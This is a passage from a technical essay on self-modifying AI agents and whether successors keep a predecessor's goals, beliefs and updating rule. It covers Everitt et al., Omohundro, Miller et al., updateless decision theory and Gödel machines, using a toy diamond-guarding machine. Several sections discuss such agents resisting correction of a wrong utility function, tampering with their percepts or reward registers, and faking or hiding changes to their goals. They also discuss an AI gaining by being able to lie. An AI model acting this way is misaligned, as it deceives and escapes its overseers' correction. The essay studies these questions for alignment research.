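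Theorem 15 applies to an ignorant agent whose beliefs, utility function and available policies all disregard past modifications. For this agent, two policies that differ only in which successor they install at one point have exactly the same ignorant value. The agent has no motive either to damage itself or to avoid doing so, so it may install a terrible successor simply because of how it breaks the tie.

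### Why realistic choices stay good

Theorem 16 concerns the realistic agent. It assumes *modification independence*: the agent's utility function and its probabilities for the next percept may depend on what it has done to the world and what it has sensed, but not on which policies it has installed. Suppose π₁ maximises the realistic value function. Then, at every step t and whatever percepts arrive,

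$$Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}(h,\pi_t(h))=Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}(h,\pi_1(h))$$

In words, whichever policy is in charge by step t will pick an action as good, by the original utility function, as the one π₁ would have picked. The proof is by induction:

1. At the first step π₁ itself is in charge, and it is optimal by assumption.
2. Suppose that π_t, the policy in charge at step t, picks an optimal action. The action consists of a world action ǎ and a next policy π_{t+1}.
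3. Suppose, for contradiction, that after some percept x* the policy π_{t+1} would do worse than π₁. After any other percept it does at most as well as π₁, because π₁ is optimal after every history.
4. Compare the alternative action that consists of the same ǎ and the next policy π₁. By modification independence, every percept is as likely as before, and the original utility function gives the next history the same number.
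5. The two actions therefore differ only in what happens after the percept. The agent gives every percept a probability above 0, including x*, so handing over to π₁ has the higher expected value.
6. But then the action in step 2 was not optimal, which is a contradiction. So π_{t+1} acts optimally after every percept, and the same argument applies to the step after that.

The proof also relies on π₁ having the same value after a given course of events, whichever modifications led there. Everitt and colleagues establish this by showing that at least one optimal policy ignores past modifications and never modifies itself. Every other optimal policy must have the same value as that one.

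Step 5 shows why the probabilities have to be above 0. If the diamond machine were certain that its camera would never read "alarm", it would have no reason to reject a successor that would throw the diamond away if it did. Similarly, the conclusion covers only the histories that the agent's own choices lead to, so a successor can have an absurd rule for what to do after opening the vault door, as long as it never opens the door.

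Hibbard had already proved a related result, his Proposition 4, in which the agent never changes its policy. His agent also chooses an action and a next policy together, and values the pair by its present utility function. He assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent replaces its policy only with a strictly better one. A strictly better policy would have to lead, after at least one possible observation, to a better choice of action and next policy than the agent's own. No such policy exists, because the agent always makes the best such choice.

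Hibbard's result depends largely on the rule that an agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. Hibbard defends the rule by asking why an agent would go to the effort of modifying itself for no gain, and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same rule. Everitt and colleagues object that Hibbard therefore shows only that some optimal policy doesn't modify itself, which is also true of ignorant agents. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. They consider this more relevant to safety, where the aim is to show that things can't go wrong, not just that they can go right.

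### What the theorem preserves

A realistic agent may still change itself a great deal. The machine in the first section had no reason to prefer its own copy to a box with two lines of code that would act the same way. Hibbard's rule would make it stay as it is, but Theorem 16 allows it to build the box, which contains no utility function. It could also build a successor that values a scratched diamond at 0.6, since that successor would lock down on the same readings. So the theorem supports the inheritance claim only in a weak sense. It guarantees that later versions will keep acting as well as the original would have, by the original's standards, but they need not store its utility function or agree with it about every outcome.

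The agent may also discard habits that its designers wanted it to keep. Designers sometimes make a learning agent try actions at random so that it doesn't get stuck with a wrong model of the world. This usually lowers expected utility by the agent's own probabilities, so a realistic agent may stop trying random actions. If the designers want the utility function itself to change as the agent learns, a realistic agent will want to become one that doesn't learn. If they gave it the wrong utility function, the agent will resist correction.

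Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by the total utility it can expect, judged by its original utility function u₁ and taking its self-modifications into account. The realistic value function is the same quantity, written out one step at a time. They therefore call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", because an agent built to maximise expected u₁ will choose successors that lead to the most expected u₁.

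This limits what "it optimises a fixed utility function" can explain. If we know that an agent is designed to use the realistic value function, we can predict that it will reject D. We can't predict this from the phrase alone, since it doesn't specify which of the three value functions the agent uses, and all three predecessors in the table start with the same U. The theorem does add a non-tautological result, that later policies, each making its own decisions, will not drift away from what was best by u₁. This result depends on modification independence as well as on the value function.

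The theorem also does not show that intelligence makes an agent realistic, because the hedonistic agent can predict its future perfectly and still abandon its utility function. Everitt and colleagues note that Theorem 14 also holds for a version of this agent that correctly foresees how its successors will act. Such an agent installs D even though it knows that D will leave the diamond to the thief. Omohundro, by contrast, expected almost every sufficiently powerful system to guard its goals.

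Defenders of Omohundro could reply that this agent never had U as its goal. Miller and colleagues say this about an AI that tampers with its own internal measure of progress. In their view, its goal was always to make that measure high, and we were wrong about what it wanted. This is a reasonable way to describe the hedonistic agent, but it makes Omohundro's claim harder to test, because if we revise our account of the goal whenever an agent seems to abandon it, no agent will ever count as having abandoned its goal.

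### From histories to worlds

Theorem 16 is about utility functions of histories, whereas Omohundro recommended goals about the world. He imagined a chess robot with a register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make the register's count as large as possible, it can increment the register without playing chess. He thought the problem would disappear if the goal described what should happen in the world. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* similarly restricts the term "goal system" to utility functions that encode value for states of affairs, excluding agents whose only goal is to maximise reward.

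A goal about world states can enter the model as u(h) = E[U | h], the agent's estimate of U given its history. A realistic agent that maximises u ranks its successors as it would by expected U. (The function u has the agent's probabilities built into it, so what the theorem holds constant is U and those probabilities together.)

The theorem does not rule out the agent corrupting its percepts. In a footnote, Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic chess agent might leave its utility function alone and alter the chessboard program so that the agent gets a high reward. An agent has a motive to do this if its utility function rewards certain percepts, but not if the function estimates U and the agent understands what the tampering does.

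Omohundro claimed that almost all systems would protect both their utility functions and the systems that measure utility. These protections need separate arguments, because an agent can have one without the other. A realistic predecessor that values "quiet" readings will keep that goal and build C, the successor with a picture over its lens. A hedonistic predecessor that values the diamond does not need to cover the lens, because it can install D.

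Modification independence also becomes a stronger assumption when U is a function of world states. It can fail in several ways, and each failure invalidates step 4 of the proof, where the agent swaps one successor for another and everything else stays the same.

First, the successor can affect the percepts. B's better camera gives fewer alarms than A's, and the predecessor strictly prefers B. This doesn't contradict the theorem that replacing an optimal policy gains nothing, because the theorem assumes that percepts have the same probabilities whichever successor is in charge. A modeller can restore that assumption here by treating the camera as part of the world and a camera upgrade as a world action, so that only the program counts as the successor.

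Second, the successor can affect the world without affecting the percepts. Suppose a more elaborate program makes the processor run so hot that it damages the diamond, and the camera can't show the damage. Every percept is as likely as before, so the assumption of Everitt and colleagues still holds. If u takes only world actions and percepts as input, the theorem holds for u as well, but u no longer estimates U correctly because it leaves out the heat. For a goal about the world, then, modifications must affect neither the percepts nor the hidden states. In the terms of a POMDP, the probabilities T and O may depend only on the world part of each action.

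Third, U can refer to what the agent is made of. Omohundro's example is a utility function equal to the total time that the agent's stored utility function has the value zero. The agent can best maximise this by overwriting the stored function. He thinks such a utility function is too obscure for anyone to want to build. He also mentions an agent that deletes parts of a very large utility function because it expects never to need them and storing them uses resources. Neither change is a mistake by the agent's present standards. Both arise because a utility function in a real machine is a physical object that takes up space and can have effects of its own.

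A designer could make U depend on the agent's makeup by penalising every self-modification. Everitt and colleagues think this is unnecessary for a realistic agent, and it could block harmless changes such as faster code. Omohundro doubts that it would work, because an agent with a built-in revulsion against changing its own code might build a proxy to run the changed code instead.

### When a different goal serves the present one

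In every case so far, nothing outside the agent has responded to which utility function the agent has. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with an exception. An agent might add to its utility function a desire for revenge, even when revenge would set back its other goals, and then show the new function to a potential attacker. If the attacker believes it, he may stay away, and then the agent never has to take revenge.

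Miller and colleagues develop this idea, arguing that an agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to make it better off by its current function. Usually, this will be the case only if the agent cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of its utility function. Miller and colleagues expect an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent in its world to keep its original function, because it wouldn't have to care how others treated it.

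In one two-step game, Alice can be nice or mean to an AI, which promises to reward her if she is nice. But once she has been nice, rewarding her would only make the AI worse off. Alice foresees that the AI would break its promise, so she is mean. Both would do better if the AI could give itself a strong aversion to breaking its word and Alice could see that it had.

The diamond machine could face the same problem. Suppose a watchman offers to sit by the vault all night, which would make theft impossible. In return he wants a sliver of the diamond in the morning, which would reduce U to 0.97. He asks to inspect the successor's utility function before he agrees. If he finds U, he will leave, because a successor with U would refuse to pay him once the diamond was safe, since keeping it whole is worth 1. Now add a candidate W, whose function matches U but assigns 0 to any outcome in which W breaks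 a promise. W will pay, so the watchman will stay. By the predecessor's own U and probabilities, W is worth 0.97 and A is worth 0.954, so the predecessor should build W.

Miller and colleagues raise a puzzle about such cases. If W's behaviour scores higher by U, why doesn't the machine keep U and simply behave as W would? Their answer is that changing the function is part of the successful behaviour. The watchman responds to the function he finds, and nothing the machine does later can make up for his having left. In the proof of Theorem 16, this is again a failure of step 4, since replacing W with the original policy changes what the watchman does. (The new utility function is not essential. If the watchman inspected the successor's program for its behaviour, a timer that released the sliver at dawn would satisfy him just as well.)

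When the machine chooses to build W, it still optimises its original function, U, because it picks the candidate with the highest expected U. The mechanism claim therefore holds for the predecessor. The inheritance claim fails, because W pays the watchman when refusing would be better by U. Whether the machine and its successor together act as if they maximised U depends on when we judge them. In the evening, building W and then paying is the best available plan by U, but by the morning paying is no longer the best action by U. In this case, Omohundro is right that the agent judges a new goal by its present one, but wrong to conclude that it will keep the present one.

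The other examples in the paper have the same structure. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that visibly hates receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, although two such agents will get nothing. An agent can discourage blackmail by giving itself a publicly visible aversion to paying. In another example, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it, so it changes its utility function to make green paperclips extremely painful to it. The enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of making more paperclips.

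All of this depends on other agents being able to verify the change. The agent would do even better by its old utility function if it could pretend to change, or hide a program that would later switch it back, so other agents will demand evidence that is hard to fake. A reputation for honesty can also provide some of this assurance without any change to the utility function, although Miller and colleagues think reputations will matter less among agents that can rewrite themselves after a betrayal.

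An honest utility function isn't always an advantage either. In another of their games, an AI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The AI gets 1 if the attacker leaves, 0.8 if the attacker only raids the fields, and 0 if the attacker destroys the castle. An attacker who is unsure of the castle's strength will only raid. If the AI can't lie, it will announce a strong castle, and the attacker will leave. But the attacker will then infer from silence that the castle is weak, and destroy it, so the honest AI can expect 0.5. An AI known to be capable of lying can expect 0.8, because the attacker will stay unsure whatever it says.

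A series of such changes can end very badly by the standards of the first utility function. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance. To make it binding, each adopts a utility function that weights both products equally, expecting to do better by its old function as a result. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful third agent whose goal is more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, and which threatens war unless they adopt that goal. Suppose war would leave 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while surrender would lead to no paperclips and 300 thumbtacks. With equal weights, war is worth 100 and surrender is worth 150, so both agents surrender. The former paperclip maximiser now has the goal of reducing the number of paperclips, although each choice it made was the best one by the utility function it had at the time.

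Miller and colleagues suggest that the paperclip maximiser should have added a clause to its first change, giving itself a massive penalty for any later change that would be worse by its original function. All its successors would then reject goals that were worse by that function, even though none of them would be maximising it. However, the clause could weaken the alliance, because the thumbtack maximiser has less reason to trust a partner that could easily stop valuing thumbtacks after a later change.

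## Why the predecessor's beliefs must be carried over too

The agents that Miller and colleagues describe go wrong by changing their utility functions. An agent can also build a bad successor without changing its utility function. Suppose the diamond machine considers a candidate E, which has U and the same camera as A, but which starts the night assigning a probability of 0.7 to a theft, while the machine assigns 0.1. If E sees "quiet", its belief in a thief falls only to 0.07 / 0.34, about 0.206. It then values doing nothing at 0.794 and a lockdown at 0.8, so it locks down, as it also does on an alarm. By the predecessor's probabilities, E is worth 0.8 and A is worth 0.954, although both maximise expected U without error.

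Because expected utility depends on probabilities as well as on U, the predecessor also has to decide which probabilities its successor should have.

### Deriving the best successor

Let π(x) be the action that a policy π gives for the camera reading x, and let P be the predecessor's probabilities. The predecessor values the policy at

$$V(\pi)=\sum_w P(w)\sum_x P(x\mid w)\,U(w,\pi(x))=\sum_x\Big[\sum_w P(w)\,P(x\mid w)\,U(w,\pi(x))\Big]$$

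The second form contains the same terms, grouped by reading. Each bracket involves the action for only one reading, so the predecessor can pick the best action for each reading separately. By Bayes' rule, P(w)P(x | w) equals P(x)P(w | x), so the bracket for x is

$$P(x)\sum_w P(w\mid x)\,U(w,\pi(x))$$

P(x) is the same whichever action the policy gives, so it can't affect which one is best. The best action after x is therefore the one with the highest expected U according to the predecessor's prior, updated on x. For the diamond machine, the "alarm" bracket is 0.144 for a lockdown and 0.09 for doing nothing. The "quiet" bracket is 0.656 for a lockdown and 0.81 for doing nothing. The larger values from each bracket, 0.144 and 0.81, add up to 0.954, the value of A.

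When there are several steps, the predecessor can apply this argument to the last step, treat the results as the outcomes of the step before, and work backwards. The ideal successor therefore behaves as if it had the utility function U and the predecessor's prior, and updated by Bayes' rule.

Economists call the underlying property *dynamic consistency*, meaning that an agent's updated preferences agree with the choices it would have made in advance for each contingency. Hanany and Klibanoff call it "the primary justification for Bayesian updating" in expected utility theory. Ghirardato's *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (2002) derives expected utility and Bayesian updating from one set of axioms and proves how the two relate to dynamic consistency.

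If the handover happens in the middle of the night, the predecessor must also pass on what it has observed, and the successor must count that evidence only once. Suppose the camera has read "alarm", which raised the predecessor's belief in a thief from 0.1 to 0.5. The successor can receive either the original 0.1 with the log of readings, or the 0.5 without the log. If it receives the 0.5 and also updates on the log, it will start at 0.9. If a second, independent reading is "quiet", the belief should fall from 0.5 back to 0.1, where doing nothing is best. This successor's belief would instead fall from 0.9 to 0.5, and it would lock the vault.

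The successor may still come to disagree with the predecessor. The predecessor expects B, with its better camera, to reach conclusions that A would not have reached, and it welcomes them because they come from evidence. But E disagrees because it started from a different belief. If the predecessor had a reason to think that E's 0.7 was closer to the truth, it would already have used that reason to revise its own 0.1.

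### What better evidence is worth

The predecessor values B at 0.9774 and A at 0.954. The difference, 0.0234, is the *value of information* of the better camera, the amount by which the extra evidence raises expected utility when the agent can act on it. Catching more thieves adds 0.0072, because B misses a thief with probability 0.001 rather than A's 0.01, and each extra thief caught adds 0.8 to U. Raising fewer false alarms adds the other 0.0162, because B raises one with probability 0.009 rather than A's 0.09, and each one avoided prevents a scratch that would lower U by 0.2. If fitting the new camera put the diamond at risk, the predecessor would accept the risk as long as it lowered expected U by less than 0.0234.

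As the case of the covered lens showed, free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and then maximises. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967. In the 1950s, David Blackwell had already shown that one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every such agent, whatever its priors and goals, if and only if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. Flipping about 9.2% of the 99% camera's readings at random would make it right 90% of the time. So no such agent, including E, can expect to do worse with the 99% camera than with the 90% one.

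How much an agent gains from a camera does depend on its prior, but a successor's prior matters less when its evidence is strong. E gains nothing from the 90% camera, because it locks down regardless of the reading. With the 99% camera, E would trust a "quiet" reading enough to do nothing, and by its own probabilities it would gain 0.0538. It would then act as B does, so the predecessor would value both at 0.9774.

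### Two successors that always lock down

Another candidate, F, has the predecessor's prior of 0.1 and the same camera as A, but it counts every outcome in a world with a thief 21 times as heavily as U does. After "quiet", the worlds with a thief have probability 0.01, which F counts as 0.21, and the worlds without one have probability 0.81. A lockdown scores 0.8 × (0.21 + 0.81) = 0.816 and doing nothing scores 0.81, so F locks down. An alarm makes a thief more likely, so F locks down then too. Because F always locks down, as E does, the predecessor rates it at 0.8.

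The factor of 21 is the ratio of E's prior odds of a theft to the predecessor's. E's odds are 0.7 to 0.3, or 7/3, and the predecessor's are 0.1 to 0.9, or 1/9.

| | Theft | No theft |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor's prior | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| F's multiplier on U | 21 | 1 |
| Prior × multiplier | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| The same, divided by 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The last row is E's prior. F's score for any policy is therefore three times E's, so the two rank all policies in the same order. They would agree about other cameras and other ways of locking the vault, and would accept the same worsening of the diamond's condition in exchange for information.

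The general rule is that one can reweight the probabilities and divide the utilities by the same weights. Take any positive weights k(w) and let Z be the sum of k(w)P(w) over all worlds. Then

$$P'(w)=\frac{k(w)\,P(w)}{Z},\qquad U'(w,a)=\frac{U(w,a)}{k(w)}$$

$$\sum_w P'(w)\,U'(w,a)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_w P(w)\,U(w,a)$$

The constant 1/Z affects every action alike, so it doesn't change which one an agent chooses. The two agents also choose alike after seeing the same evidence x, because updating multiplies each world's term in both sums by the same P(x | w). Setting k to 21 for worlds with a thief and 1 for the others turns F into E.

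E has the predecessor's U but the wrong prior, while F has the predecessor's prior but the wrong U. On the night in question, the predecessor has no reason to prefer either, but in a longer job it can. Suppose the successor will guard the vault for years and learns each morning whether a thief came. If E treats the rate of thefts as unknown, it will see that they happen on about one night in ten, lower its estimate, and come to act like A. F already has the right estimate, so the record will not change its behaviour. An E that was certain of its 0.7 would ignore the record and go on matching F. A predecessor handing over a long job therefore has reason to prefer a successor with a wrong prior it can correct over one with the wrong values.

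### Can preferences reveal beliefs?

In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that an agent's preferences among actions determine both its probabilities and its utility function if those preferences satisfy certain axioms. He separated *states*, such as whether there is a thief, from *consequences*, such as a scratched diamond, and assumed that a consequence is worth the same in every state. F violates this assumption, because a scratched diamond is worth 21 times as much to it in a world with a thief as in one without. Economists call such a utility function *state-dependent*. Someone who applied Savage's method to F would conclude that F's prior for a theft was 0.7.

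Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane raised this difficulty in 1990. An example with two currencies shows why axioms about preferences can't remove it. A trader is indifferent between winning a dollar if candidate X is elected and winning a dollar if candidate Y is. If a dollar is worth the same to her whoever wins, she thinks the candidates equally likely to win. But suppose a dollar will buy 100 yen if X wins and 200 yen if Y wins, and yen, not dollars, have a constant value for her. Then her indifference means that she gives X a probability of 2/3. Both descriptions satisfy Savage's assumption, and they differ only in which consequences keep their value.

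The assumption is even less justified for a world-based utility function, because U's score depends partly on whether a thief is present. A designer might want a machine that cares more about saving a diamond from thieves than about keeping an unthreatened one shiny, and in that case F would have the right goal.

One way to tell E and F apart is to ask what each would do under hypothetical probabilities. If both took the chance of a theft to be 0.1, E would adopt A's policy and F would still always lock down. Economists have used such preferences to infer beliefs, but nothing the agents do on the night reveals them. A predecessor that can read its candidates' code may not need to ask, provided the code stores beliefs and values separately. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that representations which determine the same preferences, including state-dependent ones, are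 not all psychologically equivalent. On that view, E and F can have different beliefs even when no choice reveals the difference.

A more radical response denies that there was any fact to find. Wei Dai's post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* lists several interpretations of probability. In one, all possible worlds are real, and an agent's probabilities represent how much it cares about each. E and F would then describe the same pattern of caring in two ways. *Probabilities are not the right concept* likewise denies that a 10% chance of rain tomorrow refers to any tangible fact about the world, and proposes replacing probabilities. If probabilities represent caring, the predecessor's prior would be part of its goal, which strengthens the case for passing it on. However, this interpretation doesn't explain why the open-minded E should revise its 0.7 after a thousand quiet nights. The revision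 is easy to explain if the 0.7 was an estimate of how often thieves come.

### Doing without complete worlds

In all of this, U takes a complete world as its input. Demski (2020) argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that a rational agent needs no such function. He aims to replace a view he calls "reductive utility", which holds that possible worlds are physical configurations of the universe, that utility is a function from worlds to numbers, and that a computer could calculate this function to any desired accuracy.

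Demski's alternative draws on a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. The theory starts from events, such as "the camera reads quiet", and the agent gives each event both a probability P and a desirability V. If the agent had a utility function, V would be its expected utility given the event, but the theory doesn't require one. Nor does it require any event to describe the world completely. What it requires is that the numbers fit together. If A and B cannot both happen, then

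$$V(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)\,V(A)+P(B)\,V(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

Suppose the diamond machine follows its usual policy. It gives "there is a thief" a desirability of 0.72 and "there is no thief" a desirability of 0.98, which average to 0.954 when weighted by their probabilities, 0.1 and 0.9. "Alarm" has a desirability of 0.8 and "quiet" has about 0.988, and their weighted average is also 0.954. The machine could store and use these numbers without scoring a whole world. After a reading x, the new desirability of an event A is the old desirability of "A and x". A successor that inherits the probability P and desirability V of every event therefore also inherits the way they change with evidence.

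This theory doesn't fully separate beliefs from values either. When desirabilities have limits, an agent can shift its probabilities and keep its ranking of every event. With V₀ as the average desirability (here 0.954) and any c small enough to keep the bracket positive, the transformation is

$$P'(A)=P(A)\,\big[1+c\,(V(A)-V_0)\big],\qquad V'(A)=\frac{V(A)}{1+c\,(V(A)-V_0)}$$

If c is −3, the probability of a thief rises from 0.1 to about 0.17, the desirability of a thief falls from 0.72 to about 0.42, and the ranking of all events stays the same.

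Demski's main example of what the theory makes possible is an agent that gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. No program can compute this utility from a complete record of the world, because it would search for ever if the record never showed a press. Mennen's continuity requirement also rules the function out. But the agent can still have expectations about it. Suppose it gives probability 0.25 to never pressing and 0.75 × 2⁻ⁿ to pressing on day n. Its expected utility starts at 5, then drops to 2 after one day without a press and to about −1.4 after two. The agent can calculate these figures easily, and it would press at once because pressing is worth 10.

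One reviewer of the post replied that this calculation is easy only because the example has an easy prior. Suppose instead that a randomly chosen computer program determines the presses, with a press on day n if the program halts after n steps. An agent can compute the probability of any finite run of days. But the probability that a press ever happens is a version of Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs uncomputable goals. Because the theory doesn't specify a language for the events, the reviewer thought it offers at best a hint about how an agent should keep its goals when its picture of the world changes.

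Another reader, Ben Pace, had held the reductive view and credited the post with changing how he thought about rationality. Demski later conceded that he had set up "a false dichotomy for illustration" and had bundled together claims about beliefs, utilities and computability. These claims are separable, since an agent can attach its values to events and still have a computable utility function. The diamond machine's goal causes no trouble on either view. The theory does establish that a predecessor can have a coherent goal to pass on even if it contains no function that scores complete worlds.

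### A problem in which updating loses

The derivation of the best successor assumed that what the successor does after one reading does not affect what happens after another. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes a case where it does. In the version that Demski and colleagues use, a perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this, and its utility is the money it gains.

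Let d be 1 for a policy that pays on heads and 0 for one that refuses. Before the toss, the value of the policy is

$$V=\tfrac12(-10\,d)+\tfrac12(100\,d)=45\,d$$

Before the toss, paying is worth $45 and refusing is worth nothing. If the coin lands heads and the agent updates, the tails branch has probability 0, only the $10 loss remains, and the agent refuses. A predecessor that chooses a successor before the toss will therefore reject an exact copy of itself if the copy updates and then maximises. The derivation fails because the action for heads also appears in the bracket for tails, so the predecessor can't choose the best action for each branch separately.

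In the previous section, when the watchman inspected the diamond machine's successor, the machine built W, which had a different utility function. Here the better successor can have the same utility function and the same prior. It differs from the copy only in what it does with the evidence that the coin landed heads.

Nesov's own figures were $100 and $10,000, which make the policy of paying worth $4,950. He points out that an agent with advance notice could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused, but in his story it first hears of the game after the toss. One commenter objected that the coin has already landed and that paying can't improve the agent's chances. Another replied that an agent that wants to be the sort that pays should pay when the time comes. The objection has force for an agent that has seen the coin and cares only about what it can still get, but not for a predecessor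 that chooses before the toss.

A further objection is that the agent might instead meet a second being, No-mega, that rewards agents who would have refused Omega. The best policy therefore depends on the prior, but this does not justify updating. If No-mega pays $100 and the agent meets it with probability p, playing Omega's game otherwise, then a policy of paying Omega is worth 45(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 100p. The agent should plan to pay if p is below 9/29, about 0.31.

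In a symmetrical version of the game, Omega asks for $10 however the coin lands, then hands over $100 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that would pay either way is guaranteed to end up $90 ahead. An agent that updates on the coin sees the $10 as a pure loss, so it refuses and gets nothing.

The economist Galanis defines *consequentialism* as the requirement that an agent's preferences after an event do not depend on its past actions, on payoffs it has missed, or on events that did not happen. Ordinary expected utility satisfies both consequentialism and dynamic consistency. In counterfactual mugging an agent has to give one of them up, because what it would do on heads changes what it gets on tails. If it refuses to pay, it ignores the tails branch and so breaks with its earlier plan. If it pays, it keeps to the plan, but its choice then depends on an event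 that did not happen.

### Updateless decision theory

Under *updateless decision theory* (UDT), an agent keeps to the policy that is best according to its prior beliefs. Dai (2009) introduced the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* by asking what an AI's program S should return when its memories and sensory data form the input X. The AI has a list of programs that might be the universe, some of which contain S. For each possible output, it estimates how all those programs would run if S returned that output on X, and it picks the output with the highest expected utility. It never sets a program's probability to zero. A program that doesn't depend on what S does with X adds the same amount to the expected utility of every output, so it doesn't affect the choice.

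In most problems this leads to the same choices as Bayes' rule. Dai gives the example of an AI that predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls, and is scored on the accuracy of its probabilities. The outputs with the best average score are 1/2 for the first ball being red, 4/9 for the second if the first was red, and 3/8 for the third if the first two were. An agent that updated would give the same answers. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the tails branch depends on S, so the AI takes it into account and pays.

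Demski and colleagues distinguish two versions of the theory. UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, and UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy:

$$\pi^*(o)=\arg\max_a E_P[U\mid \pi^*(o)=a]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi^*=\arg\max_\pi E_P[U\mid \pi^*=\pi]$$

Here o is the observation, π* is the agent's actual policy, and P is still the prior. The versions can differ when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a green and a red button twice, forgetting its first choice but knowing which try it is on. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If UDT 1.0 gives its other choice less than a one-third chance of being green, it will press red. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and presses green both times. (Whether such agents would leave themselves unmodified is a separate matter, which needs further assumptions.)

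UDT also sometimes uses what it learns. In another example from Demski and colleagues, Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice flips first. The agent should update on these flips exactly when Omega's reasoning does. If Omega rewards the agent for what it would have done after the same flips, the agent should pay only while the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row the probability is 11/12, so it should refuse. If Omega instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, the flips are irrelevant and the agent should always pay.

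The drawback of this policy is that an updateless agent never stops deferring to its early beliefs. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* explains that an agent that likes commitments can't make them all when it first exists, because no real agent can think of them all at once. UDT therefore lets it make them retroactively. But Dai's version also judges those commitments by the agent's early beliefs about logic and mathematics. Demski and colleagues concede that these beliefs may be almost arbitrary in an agent with limited computing power. A successor that treats them as final could reject options that the predecessor would have wanted after an hour's thought.

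### What has to stay fixed

One comment under Dai's post suggests a simpler rule, that an AI should do what its creator would want. Suppose the creator had unlimited time and wrote a table of the best output for every possible input. The AI should then return the table's output for the input it actually receives. Another commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory. The rule describes the successor that a predecessor would choose if the two share a utility function and the predecessor can foresee every case.

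To write the table, the creator would need a utility function and probabilities for worlds, including how percepts arise in each of them. C, the successor with a picture over its lens, has U, gives a theft a probability of 0.1 and updates by Bayes' rule, but it is worth only 0.9 because it is wrong about its camera. The creator would also need a rule for using evidence. The copy that refuses Omega has the right utility function and probabilities, but not the right rule.

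The inheritance claim therefore guarantees a good successor only if "the same U" means U together with the prior and the rule. In the diamond problem the rule can be Bayesian updating, but in counterfactual mugging it has to keep the branches that the evidence has ruled out. When the predecessor compares candidates, it holds fixed the ranking of policies that U and its prior produce together. A successor with different beliefs can still match that ranking if its values differ in a way that compensates. For example, it could give a theft a probability of 0.7 and count outcomes in worlds with a thief 1/21 as heavily as U does, and it would choose exactly as A does.

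## Trusting a successor whose actions cannot be predicted

A predecessor builds a clever successor largely because it can't write down the best output for every possible input. If it could, a table of those outputs would already contain every decision, and it would not need the successor. The diamond machine has not faced this problem so far. Its camera delivers one of two words, so it could list in advance what each candidate would do.

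Another candidate, N, has a camera that takes a picture of a million black or white pixels. N's program studies the picture for an hour before deciding whether to lock the vault. There are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures, and the predecessor's processor is too slow to work out N's response to even one of them before morning.

This difficulty is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who found it hard to write about characters much more intelligent than himself because he would have had to be as intelligent as they were to know what they would do. Similarly, an AI that could foresee every move of a smarter successor could make those moves itself.

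An agent can often predict results without predicting actions. A beginner playing a chess champion can't predict the champion's next move, but can predict who will win. If the diamond machine knows that N will judge correctly 99% of the time, both when there is a thief and when there isn't, it can value N at 0.9774, the same as B, without knowing how N will respond to any particular picture. Finding a reason to believe the 99% figure is the hard part. Demski and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff with the *Vingean Principle*, which requires a theory of trust to work for a predecessor that can't predict its successor's actions. This predecessor has to reason from the successor's general properties, such as its goal and decision rule.

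### Rewrites that come with a proof

The Gödel machine requires the strongest possible reason for trusting a successor. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) gives it two initial programs. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the utility function u.

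The proof searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a program called *switchprog* and a proof. It continues until it has a proof of the *target theorem*, which states that running switchprog now leads to higher utility than leaving the present code p as it is:

$$E[u\mid \text{run switchprog now}]\;>\;E[u\mid \text{leave } p \text{ as it is}]$$

The machine then runs switchprog, which may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher.

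The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the proof searcher may find later, because the searcher keeps running if the machine leaves p as it is. Suppose one rewrite would add 2 to expected utility but would prevent the searcher from finding another an hour later that would add 5. The target theorem is then false for the first rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal, relative to its axioms, its resources and its initial method of searching.

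A proof can also be about probabilities. If the diamond machine's axioms included its prior, its U and the accuracy of both cameras, it could prove that B is worth more than A. It would then have to subtract the utility lost to the time spent on the proof, since Schmidhuber's utility function also counts computation.

What the proof guarantees depends on u. In Schmidhuber's typical case, it is the expected sum of future rewards:

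$$u(s,Env)=E_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\;s,Env\Big]$$

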